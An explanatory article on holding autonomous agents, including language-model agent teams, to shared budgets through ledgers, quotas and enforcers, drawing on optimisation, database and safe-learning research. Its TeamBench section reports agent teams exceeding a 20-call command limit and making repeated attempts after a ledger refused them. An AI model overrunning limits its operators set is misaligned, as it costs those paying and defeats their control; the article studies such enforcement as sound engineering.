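# How autonomous agents can be held to shared constraints while each optimises its own actions

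## What is an enforced shared constraint?

An enforced shared constraint is a limit or rule that several independent decision-makers have to respect together, with some mechanism that can stop or penalise a breach. Electric cars charging from one power line are a common example. Each charger sets its own rate and each owner would like a full battery soon, but the line has limited capacity, and whether the total load stays within it depends on all the chargers' rates. The same structure appears when software agents spend from one budget or robots share a warehouse floor.

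Control engineers, machine-learning researchers and students of institutions have all worked on such problems. Their vocabularies differ, so the terms come first.

### Agents, objectives and the enforcer

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) defines an agent as an autonomous entity that makes its own decisions and acts to achieve its goals. This definition covers robots, trading programs, firms and language models that can run commands. An agent's local objective is whatever it tries to achieve through its own choices, such as a profit, a score or a finished task. A local objective need not be selfish. Ten agents may all work for one owner while each sees and improves only its own part of the job.

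*Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) gives an early account of why autonomous agents need coordinating. One agent's action can interfere with another's, as when two mobile robots head for the same narrow exit and collide. The group's result may also have to meet a condition as a whole, which Jennings called a global constraint. For example, a team building a house may have £250,000 to spend, or a distributed monitoring system may have to react to critical events within 30 seconds. Jennings argued that agents are unlikely to meet such conditions if they act in isolation and only optimise their own performance.

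A shared constraint is a condition on the agents' joint actions, or on the state those actions produce together, and no single agent's action determines whether it is met. For example, a budget is a condition on a sum, and a minimum distance between two robots is a condition on a pair of positions. A local constraint is one that an agent can check by itself, such as the highest rate at which a particular car can charge.

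Jennings looked for the remedy in the pledges agents make to one another and the conventions by which they review those pledges. An enforcer is something beyond these that can refuse, alter or punish an action, such as a program, a market operator or an institution. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes a team of three language-model agents with a joint allowance of 20 command runs. The enforcer is the harness, the ordinary code that carries out the models' commands, and it can refuse the twenty-first. An instruction asking the agents to stop at 20 is not an enforcer, however well they follow it, because nothing happens if they don't.

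*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) separates a violation attempt, where an agent chooses a forbidden action, from a realised violation, where the action takes effect. Global correctness means that the shared constraint holds after every action that takes effect, so attempts that an enforcer refuses do not count against it. For example, a team whose members repeatedly try to overspend is still globally correct if every attempt is refused.

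### The standard problem

Number the agents from 1 to n. Agent i picks an action xᵢ from the set Xᵢ of actions open to it. The action brings the agent a benefit fᵢ(xᵢ) and uses up an amount gᵢ(xᵢ) of something of which there is only b in all. The standard problem is then:

maximise Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

subject to Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ b, with each xᵢ in Xᵢ.

Notation varies a little between papers. Falsone, Margellos and colleagues (2016), in *Dual decomposition for multi-agent distributed optimization with coupling constraints*, minimise a sum of costs instead, and include the limit in the functions gᵢ, so that the sum of the gᵢ must not exceed zero. *Constraint-coupled Optimization with Unknown Costs* (2021) keeps b on the right-hand side and calls the structure "constraint coupled".

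The problem is difficult only because of the one inequality. Without it, as *Distributed Optimization for Smart Cyber-Physical Networks* (2019) points out, the problem would split into independent problems, one for each agent to solve alone. The inequality makes the amount left for agent i depend on what the other agents take, which agent i usually can't see. In the set-up of *Constraint-coupled Optimization with Unknown Costs*, an agent knows the limit b, its own set of actions and its own use, but not the use of the others, so it cannot work out the sum. A central computer could in principle collect all the functions and solve the whole problem at once. Falsone and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding this: the computation can become prohibitive with many agents, and every agent would have to hand over information that it may prefer to keep private.

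The sum of benefits in the formula measures the benefit to the group, but an agent that optimises its own actions maximises only its own term. Adding up each agent's separate use works for budgets and capacities, but not for every shared constraint. The distance between two robots, for example, depends on both positions at once, so it cannot be expressed as a sum of one number per robot. Constraints of this kind need a condition on the joint state.

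### Three agents and twelve units

In a small example, three agents share 12 units of a resource. An agent that takes x units gets a benefit of a·x − x²/2, where a is 4 for agent 1, 6 for agent 2 and 8 for agent 3. An agent holding x units gains from a little more at a rate of a − x. This rate falls as x grows and reaches zero at x = a, after which extra units reduce the agent's benefit.

Left alone, each agent takes units until one more would bring it no benefit. The three agents take 4, 6 and 8 units, a total of 18, but only 12 are available.

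| Units taken by agents 1, 2, 3 | Total use | Total benefit | Within the limit of 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 18 | 58 | no |
| 2, 4, 6 | 12 | 52 | yes |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 48 | yes |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 12, 0, 0 | 12 | −24 | yes |

The best split within the limit is 2, 4 and 6. Compare it with equal shares. When everyone holds 4 units, a little more is worth nothing to agent 1 but 4 per unit to agent 3. Moving one whole unit between them costs agent 1 half a point of benefit and brings agent 3 three and a half. At 2, 4 and 6 a little more is worth the same to all three agents, 2 per unit, and no transfer can raise the total. (A charge of 2 per unit would lead each agent to exactly these amounts.)

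Every agent has a reason to abandon the best split. Agent 1 would get 8 instead of 6 by going back to its preferred 4 units, agent 2 would get 18 instead of 16, and agent 3 would get 32 instead of 30. Total use rises to 14 if one agent does this and returns to 18 if all three do. The enforcer's role is to hold the agents to the best split, since calculating it does not make them follow it.

### Feasible and best

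An allocation is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints, and optimal if no other feasible allocation does better. The allocation with the highest benefit in the table violates at least one constraint. Giving all 12 units to agent 1 is feasible but leaves the group worse off than if nobody had taken anything.

Global correctness requires only feasibility. An enforcer achieves it by keeping the total at or below 12, whether the agents receive 2, 4 and 6, receive equal shares, or are all refused and left at zero. Because refusing everyone satisfies the constraint, liveness, the property that useful work continues and the agents do not block one another for ever, has to be secured separately. An enforcer can verify feasibility using the limit and a true running total. To verify that 2, 4 and 6 is the best split, it would need all three benefit functions, which the agents may not disclose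 and, if they are learning, may not know.

Research on learning agents makes the same distinction. In this field, a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the safety constraint to define the set of feasible policies, then defines the optimal policy as the one in that set with the highest expected reward.

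### At every step, on average, or in the limit

The rule "total use is at most b" is incomplete unless it specifies when it must hold. Suppose the limit is 1 unit, and the agents together use 2 units in half of the rounds and nothing in the rest. Their mean use is 1, so they exactly meet a constraint on the mean while using twice the limit in half of the rounds. This may be harmless if the limit applies to a cloud-computing bill settled at the end of the month, but not if it is the current a fuse can carry.

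A hard constraint is one that must hold at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists typical cases, such as limits on the torque on a robot's joints, the voltage in a power grid and the dose in a medical treatment. Exceeding a torque limit even once can damage the hardware beyond repair.

Much of the work on safe learning uses a weaker condition, that the expected total of some cost over a whole run stays below a threshold. This is the default assumption in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues. Wachi and colleagues explain that a cost of this form has the same structure as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in a weighted sum and apply familiar methods to it, which is part of the condition's appeal.

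Constraints vary in strictness, and Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations. A run of ten steps with a budget of ten units shows the main differences. If only the expected total has to stay within ten, the agents may use twenty units in half of the runs and none in the rest. If the total has to stay within ten in every run, they can't do this, but they may still use all ten units in a single step. Only a limit of one unit at each step prevents both.

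A limit on the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states also limits the probability of ever entering one, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the formulations. If a designer holds the expected number to 0.01 per run, the chance of any violation in a run is at most 1 per cent. But this limit can also rule out policies that meet the 1 per cent target. A policy that fails in one run out of 200, but then stays in the unsafe state for ten steps, has an expected count of 0.05 and is ruled out, although its chance of failure is only half a per cent. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a limit on the probability of failure and a limit on expected cost are not equivalent, even though a suitable choice of cost lets the second imply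 the first.

Other methods satisfy the constraint only in the limit. In many algorithms for the standard problem, the agents repeatedly exchange messages and revise their planned amounts, and the excess over b shrinks towards zero but may never reach it. Falsone and colleagues suggest that each agent start from the plan it would choose without the shared constraint, which in the example means 4, 6 and 8. If the excess then halves in each round, the planned total falls from 18 to 15, 13.5 and 12.75, and after ten rounds it is still about 12.006. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving violation-free distributed optimization under coupling constraints*, report that most existing methods for such problems offer only this kind of guarantee and so may produce no feasible answer in finite time. Their own algorithms keep every intermediate plan feasible, so the agents can stop after any round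 and use the current plan. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Constraint-coupled Resource Allocation*, call this property anytime feasibility.

How much the early excess matters depends on when the agents act. If nobody draws on the resource until the rounds end, the early excess does no harm, and a small margin can deal with what remains. If agents aim for 11.9 units instead of 12, and the excess halves as before, they are under the true limit from the sixth round on. Wu and colleagues note, however, that a large enough disturbance overruns the margin. But if the agents act on each round's figures during the calculation, as controllers in real-time systems do, a line built for 12 units actually carries 18.

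A constraint on learning agents may limit only their average cost, and the agents may meet it only after training. According to Mestres and colleagues, the usual methods for maximising reward under a limit on expected cost generally do not guarantee that limit during learning.

### Three research traditions

The standard problem comes from constrained optimisation, which typically assumes that agents cooperate and carry out whatever algorithm the designer gives them. Either the algorithm itself or a coordinator enforces the constraint. The coordinator may allocate amounts to the agents directly. *Safe Dual Gradient Method for Network Utility Maximization Problems* (2022) describes the alternative, which is to steer the agents with prices.

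Safe reinforcement learning assumes that agents do not know in advance what their actions will lead to and learn this by trial, from a reward signal and a cost signal. Training enforces the constraint by discouraging behaviour that raises the cost signal. Kushwaha and colleagues note that when a limit must hold at every step, designers often add a separate filter between the agent and its environment. They describe safe reinforcement learning with several agents as a young field with many open problems.

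Multi-agent governance assumes the least about the agents, which may be strangers' programs with unknown aims. It places enforcement outside them, in an institution with rules, monitoring and sanctions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes one such scheme, meant to work identically on rule-based programs, trained policies and language models. Researchers have long claimed that this kind of governance doesn't depend on the agents' inner workings, but according to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), earlier researchers based the claim on the design of their systems and at most verified it formally. An institution may make a forbidden action impossible or only punish it afterwards, in which case, as *Governing Governance* (2017) puts it, agents have the option to comply.

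## Why can agents that each obey their own checks still break a common limit?

Two agents share a budget of 10 units, and neither has spent anything yet. Each checks that spending 6 would not exceed 10 and then spends it, so together they spend 12. Heng uses this example to show that agents who check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. The same failure can occur with any budget of at least 1, because if both agents check before either has spent anything, each can pass its own check and spend the whole budget.

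Two different faults can produce the total of 12. The first occurs when each agent counts only its own spending. Agent 2 then overspends even if it acts an hour after agent 1, because its own count is still zero. If the agents check a shared total instead, they overspend only when both read it before either has recorded its purchase. Acting one after the other prevents this, because agent 2 then sees that 6 has been spent and only 4 is left. Language-model agents are prone to the second fault because they may work for several turns between reading a figure and acting on it.

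Database researchers call this kind of race write skew. It arises under snapshot isolation, which *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit, and under snapshot isolation each transaction works from a fixed snapshot of the data. If two transactions overlap in time, the database cancels one only when both write to the same item. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) describes a case this rule misses, in which one transaction reads x and writes y while the other reads y and writes x. They write to different items, so both succeed, even if a constraint links x and y. In the budget example, x and y are the two agents' spending records. Each agent reads a zero in the other's record and enters 6 in its own.

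Write skew still affects new commercial systems. Amazon's engineers chose snapshot isolation for their Aurora DSQL database because it cancels fewer transactions, but *Aurora DSQL* (2026) reports that write skew limits which business rules transactions can enforce. One remedy it gives customers is to arrange the data so that breaking a rule would require two transactions to write to the same item. For the budget, this means keeping a single running total that both agents have to update, so that the database cancels one of the two purchases.

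Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, applies the term "write skew" to language-model agents. In Sterling's example, one agent spends $45,000 and another spends $60,000 at the same time from a budget of $100,000. This is a loose use of the term, because the agents see only their own local state and never read each other's records, so they would overspend even if they took turns.

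### Which limits survive separate checks

Some limits hold without any contact between the agents. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives a test for identifying them. It calls a condition that must hold in every state an invariant. Suppose two copies of a state that satisfies the invariant change separately, and each copy still satisfies it after every change. A set of transactions T is invariant confluent with respect to an invariant I if merging any two copies that T can produce in this way always gives a state that satisfies I.

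If a bank account must not fall below zero, two branches can safely accept deposits without consulting each other, because merging the deposits only raises the balance. Withdrawals are not safe in the same way. If the account holds $100 and each branch pays out $60, each records a valid balance of $40, but the merged balance is minus $20. Under a spending cap, agents can safely issue refunds independently, but their separate purchases can together exceed the cap. Whether agents can safely act without consulting each other therefore depends on both the constraint and the changes they may make.

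| Constraint | Change | Safe with separate checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance stays above a minimum | Deposit | yes |
| Balance stays above a minimum | Withdrawal | no |
| Spending stays below a cap | Refund | yes |
| Spending stays below a cap | Purchase | no |
| No two records have the same ID | Agent demands a particular ID | no |
| No two records have the same ID | Server issues any ID from its own range | yes |
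| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | no |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and its employees | yes |

These results assume that merging preserves both changes. If the database kept only the last balance written, one of the two $60 withdrawals would disappear from the record even though the customer had taken the money.

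Bailis and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient. If the changes pass, a system can keep every copy valid, answer every request whose data it can reach, bring the copies into agreement over time, and never make one transaction wait for another. Each server only has to check its own copy before it commits. If the changes fail, no system can do all four. For example, if two servers lose their connection and each receives one of the $60 withdrawals, neither can tell that the other withdrawal exists. Each has to pay, as it would if its withdrawal were the only one, and the merged balance is invalid once the connection returns.

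A system whose constraint fails the test has to give up one of the four properties. Giving up global correctness would allow invalid balances, and copies that never merge are of little use when the limit applies to their sum. The system must therefore make transactions wait for one another or refuse some that look valid locally. Showing agents the total does not replace this coordination. When Heng's teams could see a live count of their command runs, which were limited to 20, they still exceeded the limit in four out of five trials.

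The designer can also divide the limit so that each agent has its own constraint. Bailis and colleagues describe a balance of $100 split among five servers, each free to pay out $20 without contacting the others. The servers coordinate only to replenish their shares. Since the shares add up to $100, five local checks are enough to protect the total. If the two agents at the start had each held a quota of 5, neither could have made its purchase of 6, although the budget could have covered one.

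The distinction matters in practice because coordination over long distances is slow. Bailis and colleagues calculate that if servers in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on each commit, only about 12 conflicting transactions can go through per second. They also tested TPC-C, a standard benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, and found that ten of its twelve invariants need no coordination. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence. Because their prototype coordinated only the numbering, it processed over 12.7 million orders per second on 200 servers, about 25 times the best earlier result. Agents that share a single budget could not expect such a gain, since nearly everything they do spends from it. The method also protects only the invariants that someone has written down.

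### When every pair agrees but the whole is impossible

In the budget example, nobody checked the total. Agents can also check with one another, find no disagreement, and still have a plan that cannot work. Suppose A, B and C each take either the morning or the evening shift. A must work the same shift as B, B must work the same shift as C, and A and C must work different shifts. Any two of these rules can be met together, but not all three, because the first two put A and C on the same shift.

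Heng, who writes the example as A = B, B = C and A ≠ C, explains how such a plan passes review. The agents compare the shifts each considers possible, not the shifts each has chosen. The check between A and B and the check between A and C both leave A free to take either shift, so they agree about A, and the same is true of B and C. If the agents had committed to particular shifts and compared those, at least one pair would have found a conflict.

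Pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents' responsibilities form a tree, because local constraints that agree pairwise then always have a joint solution. If the overlaps contain a cycle, some sets of constraints agree pairwise but have no joint solution. Heng credits this result to Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis, who proved it for databases in the early 1980s.

A chain shows why pairwise checks are enough when the links between agents form a tree. In this chain, A is linked to B and B is linked to C, but A and C are not linked. Once A and B have values that satisfy their check, some value of C will fit B's, because the check between B and C accepts the same values of B. C's value can't conflict with A's because no rule connects them. Adding a rule between A and C creates a loop, and C's value must then fit both A's and B's.

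A planner that hands work to a programmer, who hands it to a tester, forms a chain. A team in which everyone reconciles only with a central coordinator that holds the shared data forms a star. Chains and stars have no cycles, but three teams that each share an interface with the other two form one. Removing cycles is not enough to keep agents within a shared budget, because the theorem guarantees only a joint state that satisfies the constraints in the checks. The limit on the total must be one of those constraints.

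Checking larger groups helps only up to a point. Suppose ten agents form a ring, and each neighbouring pair must choose the same shift, except for one pair that must choose different shifts. Any nine of these ten rules can hold together, so only a check of all ten finds the contradiction. Heng proves that the same problem arises for every fixed group size. For some constraints, though, checking pairs is enough. If each agent can attend a meeting during one unbroken stretch of time, and every two stretches overlap, then some moment suits everybody.

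Heng also looked for such contradictions in public data. Matching programs link terms that mean the same thing in two vocabularies at a time. A chain of these links through several vocabularies can equate two separate terms in the first vocabulary. In results from a yearly competition between 2018 and 2024, 23 of 45 sets of links contained a clash that no pairwise check could detect. A clash suggests an error but doesn't prove one, because Heng's criterion assumes that different names within a vocabulary stand for different things.

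Language-model agents made the same mistake in an experiment with 40 matching tasks, all chosen because they contained such a conflict. When separate agents each handled one pair of vocabularies, their merged work still had hidden clashes in 9 tasks. The pairwise check flagged nothing, while a check of the whole network found all nine. A single agent that saw every link left no clashes, so the failure occurred because each separate agent saw only part of the network. The conflicts were harder to repair than to detect. The agents deleted 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, and their average score for matching accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

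### When nobody can see the deciding fact

An agent may also lack information on which the validity of its action depends. Let x be the true state of the world, Ω(x) what the agent observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid there. A policy chooses an action from the observation alone. Heng's observation-aliasing theorem states that a policy which is valid in every world exists exactly when, for every observation y,

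⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all worlds x with Ω(x) = y.

For a policy to always act validly, all the worlds that look the same to the agent must have at least one valid action in common. The policy takes the same action in all of those worlds, so that action has to be valid in each of them. Conversely, if every group of look-alike worlds has a common valid action, the policy can choose it. Heng acknowledges older versions of the idea in reinforcement learning and distributed computing.

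An agent can sometimes choose a valid action without knowing exactly what its partner has done. If it knows its partner has spent either nothing or 6 from a shared budget of 10, it can spend up to 4 and stay within the budget in both cases. If the partner may have spent all 10, the only action valid in every case is to spend nothing.

The theorem also applies to enforcers. Suppose a program enforces a limit of 20 command runs but records only whether any remain. Its record is the same whether ten runs remain or one, but a request for five is valid only in the first case. The program can therefore safely approve only one run at a time. If it recorded the number of runs left, it could also safely approve larger requests that fit within the limit.

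When several possible worlds look the same to an agent and no action is valid in all of them, guessing cannot guarantee a valid action. If there are k such worlds and no action is valid in more than one, a randomised policy succeeds with probability at most 1/k in the worst case. The policy chooses with the same probabilities in every world, so its chances of success across the k worlds add up to at most 1. Guessing does better if the valid actions partly overlap. For example, if three worlds allow a or b, b or c, and a or c respectively, choosing uniformly at random among the three actions succeeds with probability 2/3 in each world.

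Discussion among the agents helps only if one of them knows the missing fact. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) describe such a case in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. Agent A tosses a coin to decide whether to continue a loop, and agent B must perform one step in each round. B cannot see the coin, so any correct program has to send B a signal every round. If neither agent could see the coin, they could not learn how many rounds to run by exchanging messages.

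Heng tested the theorem on 40 tasks. In each, the language model gpt-6-sol read a log of 60 events in which three teams committed, undid and reinstated changes to a shared setting, and had to name the version currently in force. The last event was one of three operations, each leading to a different answer. The model could see this event in one form of the task, but Heng hid it in the other, so the prompt was identical for all three answers and a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right.

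| Condition | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A query tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A query tool that can reveal it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

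None of the conditions that kept the event hidden did significantly better than chance, which would give about 13 correct answers out of 40. One task is missing from the majority vote because of a technical error. The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45. In a follow-up with 80 new tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved all of them when told the current version. When they weren't told, both scored below chance, and Haiku gave the version from before the hidden event in 76 of the 80 tasks.

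A score near chance was expected because Heng built the tasks so that nothing in the prompt could identify the answer. The more informative results are that the model made no errors once it had the fact, and that Haiku filled the gap with a consistent assumption. The experiment does not estimate how often agents face such gaps in ordinary work.

### When local work is safe

Agents can skip coordination entirely if nothing one of them does bears on the others. A. J. Bernstein published conditions for this in 1966, for programs running in parallel. Let Rᵢ be the items that agent i reads and Wᵢ the items it writes. Agents i and j can safely work at the same time if

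Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅, Wⱼ ∩ Rᵢ = ∅ and Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ = ∅.

The original conditions require that neither agent writes anything the other reads or writes. Heng extends Rᵢ, the set of items agent i reads, to include every item whose value can affect whether agent i's action is valid. When two agents share a budget, whether one can validly spend depends on what the other has spent, even if it never checks that amount, so the two agents fail the extended conditions.

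Bernstein's conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Two deposits into one account fail them because both write to the same balance, although deposits are invariant confluent and therefore safe. However, checking Bernstein's conditions requires only a list of what each agent reads and writes, while the test of Bailis and colleagues requires the constraint and a rule for merging.

If the conditions fail, the agents can still do much of their work in parallel. In Heng's example, one agent designs a beam and another prices it. The pricing agent can wait for the final length, which takes longer, or start at once with the current length. If it starts at once, the enforcer must check that the length hasn't changed before accepting the quote. If it has changed, the agent has to price the beam again.

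*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) works out which changes a team of agents can make at the same time when improving a joint solution. Each agent controls one block of the solution, and a loss F measures how bad the whole solution is. F is a sum of terms, each depending on certain blocks. Ilin and Richtárik connect two blocks in a dependency graph whenever some term depends on both, then colour the graph so that connected blocks have different colours. No term depends on two blocks of the same colour, so if several blocks of one colour change at once, the total effect on F is the sum of their separate effects.

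One example has three blocks and the loss F = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)². At x = (0, 2, 2), the loss is 8. Blocks 2 and 3 share no term, so their improvements add up. Moving either one to 1 lowers the loss by 3, and moving both lowers it by 6. Blocks 1 and 2 share a term, so their changes can interfere. From the same starting point, moving only block 1 to 3 lowers the loss to 2, and moving only block 2 to −1 lowers it to 5, but making both moves raises it to 17. Two agents could therefore each check their own change against the true loss and find that it helps, yet together more than double the loss.

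In the protocol that Ilin and Richtárik propose, all agents work from the same frozen solution and submit their changes to a coordinator. The coordinator measures each change separately and accepts the improvements from the colour (a group of agents with no terms in common) that has the largest total gain. A limit on total spending adds a term that depends on every agent's part of the solution, so the coordinator can accept only one agent's change per round unless it also measures combinations of changes. Measuring combinations shortened a six-agent team's search by about 30 per cent in a robot-routing experiment.

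The protocol assumes an exact verifier, which returns the true value of F for any joint solution. Under this assumption, the shared solution never gets worse from one round to the next. A program that counts every collision in a set of planned robot routes is nearly exact. But if a software test suite misses some faults, a change it approves may make the product worse. Even an exact verifier only guarantees that the loss F won't rise, which doesn't ensure that the constraint is met. F counts collisions as penalties, so an early plan may still contain some, and the robots should not move until the verifier finds no collisions in the plan.

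Steady improvement does not always lead to the best solution either. Ilin and Richtárik exclude cases where only a simultaneous change to several blocks would help from their convergence proof. For example, suppose two agents are each responsible for one of two software modules that share an interface. If either agent changes its module alone, the modules stop working together, so the coordinator rejects each change even when making both at once would be an improvement.

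## Can a ledger or quotas hold software agents to a common budget?

A ledger can hold software agents to a common budget if every payment has to pass through it and it rejects any payment that would break the limit. Quotas do the same by giving each agent a fixed share. Neither relies on the agents' restraint. However, agents sharing a ledger may have to wait for one another, and quotas can leave money unspent. Both also need an enforcer that measures the right quantity and can determine the maximum cost of an action before it happens.

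### Reserve, then confirm or cancel

In the earlier example, two agents share 10 units and each wants to spend 6. A ledger keeps one running total of units reserved for actions in progress and another of units committed to completed actions. When agent 1 requests 6 units, the ledger checks that the request plus the two totals is no more than 10, raises the reserved total to 6 and returns a reservation number. Agent 2 then requests 6, which would bring the sum to 12, so the ledger rejects the request. If agent 1's purchase succeeds, agent 1 confirms it and the ledger moves the 6 units from reserved to committed. If the purchase fails, agent 1 cancels the reservation and agent 2 can try again.

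Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, sets out this procedure for fleets of language-model agents. For a charge c and a budget B, the ledger admits an action only if

reserved + committed + c ≤ B.

The ledger performs the test and increases the reserved total in a single step that no other request can interrupt, so two agents cannot both read the old balance and both spend it. If an agent belongs to a workflow and the workflow belongs to a customer, each with its own budget, the ledger checks all three budgets and reserves the charge in all of them or in none.

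The ledger also has to handle ordinary software faults. A network may deliver agent 1's confirmation twice, so the ledger must check the reservation number and count the confirmation only once. It must also recover its totals after a crash. Mohammadi further assumes that the ledger can identify who is spending, that there is one agreed balance, and that the charges come from a trusted source rather than from the agents. Under these conditions, the declared charges never exceed the budget, whatever the agents attempt. In Sterling's similar design, the program that approves or rejects proposals also logs each refusal and the rule that the proposal would have broken.

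### Quotas, idle shares and transfers

A quota works like a standing reservation for a whole agent. As with the balance split among five servers, total spending stays within the budget while every agent stays within its share, but an enforcer still has to refuse any agent that has used up its share.

Both mechanisms go back to the escrow method Patrick O'Neil published for databases in 1986. A transaction reserves the quantity it may need from a shared total, and other transactions can use the rest. Mohammadi uses the idea for short reservations, and Heng uses it for lasting quotas.

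The drawback of quotas, as Heng notes, is that one agent cannot borrow what another leaves unused. Suppose three agents each get 4 units from a budget of 12, but turn out to need 1, 4 and 7. A ledger would have allowed all three to take what they needed, because the total is exactly 12. Under quotas, the third agent has to stop at 4 while 3 of the first agent's units go unused.

Transferring quota between agents reduces this waste. If the system lowers the giver's quota before it raises the receiver's, a crash between the two steps loses some units but cannot let the agents exceed the budget. In the opposite order, the quotas would briefly add up to more than the budget, and both agents could spend the same units.

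Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, route such transfers through a pool. A coordinator holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the budget, and divides the rest. When an agent finishes, whatever it hasn't used goes into the pool:

pool = reserve + Σ (share − use), summed over the agents that have finished.

For example, suppose three agents share a budget of 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for language models. With 10,000 held in a reserve pool, each agent can have 30,000. If the first finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 go into the pool, which grows to 22,000. The pool is also a common budget, so it needs a ledger, but agents only have to consult it when their own share runs short. An agent that is idle but unfinished keeps its share. The formula also doesn't determine who should receive the spare units, which depends on what a unit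 is worth to each agent.

Under the same rule, an agent that delegates work to other agents must take their shares from its own budget, so those shares cannot add up to more than it holds. Adding more layers of sub-agents therefore never increases the total budget. Ye and Tan call this conservation. They tested it on 50 research topics, each passed from a researcher to an analyst to a report writer, and the shares never exceeded the common budget. This result covers only allocation, so an agent can still overspend its share.

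### The TeamBench experiments

Heng compared a ledger, quotas and a visible count in real agent teams. The teams worked on tasks from TeamBench, a benchmark that gives separate permissions to a planner, an executor that runs commands and a verifier that checks the result. All three sets of runs used gpt-6-sol at medium reasoning effort.

The ledger made no difference in the first 27 runs, where teams with and without it each passed one task in nine. Heng audited the runs after scoring and traced this to a mismatch in what the guard, the task and the grader counted. The task generator set limits between 15 and 30, but the grader always applied 20. The ledger itself worked, but the guard checked an internal tally that the task already kept within bounds, so nothing stopped the teams from issuing between 22 and 67 shell commands.

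For the second set Heng fixed the limit at 20 calls to the command tool, added up over the whole team, and made the guard and the grader count those same calls. The 60 runs covered three tasks, of which one, a budgeted workflow, tested the limit. A third set of 15 runs tried other forms of protection on that task. The main results for the budgeted workflow were:

| Arrangement | Runs over 20 calls | Runs that passed every check |
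|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ledger that refuses the 21st call | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Ordinary teams made between 57 and 72 calls. Showing them the count lowered the median from 70 to 29, still above the limit of 20. The ledger stopped every run at exactly 20 calls. It did not teach the agents to respect the limit, since the teams then made between 1 and 32 further attempts, which the ledger refused.

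A more cautious guard, which refused any call that would leave fewer than 5, also prevented overspending, but it held back some calls to do so. A single agent doing the whole task never exceeded the limit in five runs. Heng treats this result only as a reference point because the single-agent arm was not part of the controlled comparison.

Refusals did not visibly harm the work. On a scale where 1 is a complete solution, the average score on the budgeted workflow was 0.874 with the ledger and 0.860 without it. Guarded teams also scored higher on the other two tasks, by 0.820 to 0.740 and by 0.900 to 0.860. Teams with quotas scored higher still on the budgeted workflow, at 0.960, but this comparison is unreliable because the ledger teams also had to pass a separate check on the verifier's sign-off, which Heng had switched off for the quota teams.

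Five runs per arrangement are enough to show that enforcement mattered. If it had no effect, the chance of all five runs breaking the limit without enforcement and none with it would be only 0.4 per cent, and the chance of a split of four to none would be 2.4 per cent. The ledger had no violations because its code makes a 21st call impossible. Five runs are too few to show whether the limit slows the work, since the averages differ by only 0.014. The runs also do not show whether another model would have stopped at 20 calls if it had been shown the live count.

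### When the cost is known only afterwards

Each command call in TeamBench counts as one, so the charge is known in advance. A budget in tokens or dollars is harder to protect, because the provider reports a language-model call's usage only after the call ends. Ye and Tan describe an enforcer that adds up usage after each call and stops any agent that has exceeded its share. In one of their 50 trials, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the enforcer stopped it. The excess of 16,000 is more than the reserve they recommend for a budget of 100,000, so the total would also have exceeded the limit if the other agents had used their full shares.

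If the enforcer checks spending only after each call, each agent can overspend by at most one call. To prevent even that, the enforcer has to reserve the most a call could cost and refund the difference later. The system in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) estimates an upper bound from the length of the request and the limit on the length of the answer, and refuses to send the call if that bound exceeds the remaining budget. In 160 live runs with different degrees of randomness in the model's output, the system never exceeded the budget or wrongly refused a call.

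Khan's default upper bound reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. The excess is refunded after each call, so it matters little when one agent works alone, but it limits how many agents can work at once. If $10 remain and each call costs $1 but reserves $6, only one call can run at a time. An estimator that adjusts to past calls lowers the median reservation to about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider to count each request's tokens first is nearly exact but adds one to two seconds per call. The method is weakest for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden intermediate text that the cap on the answer may not cover. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own controls as the main protection.

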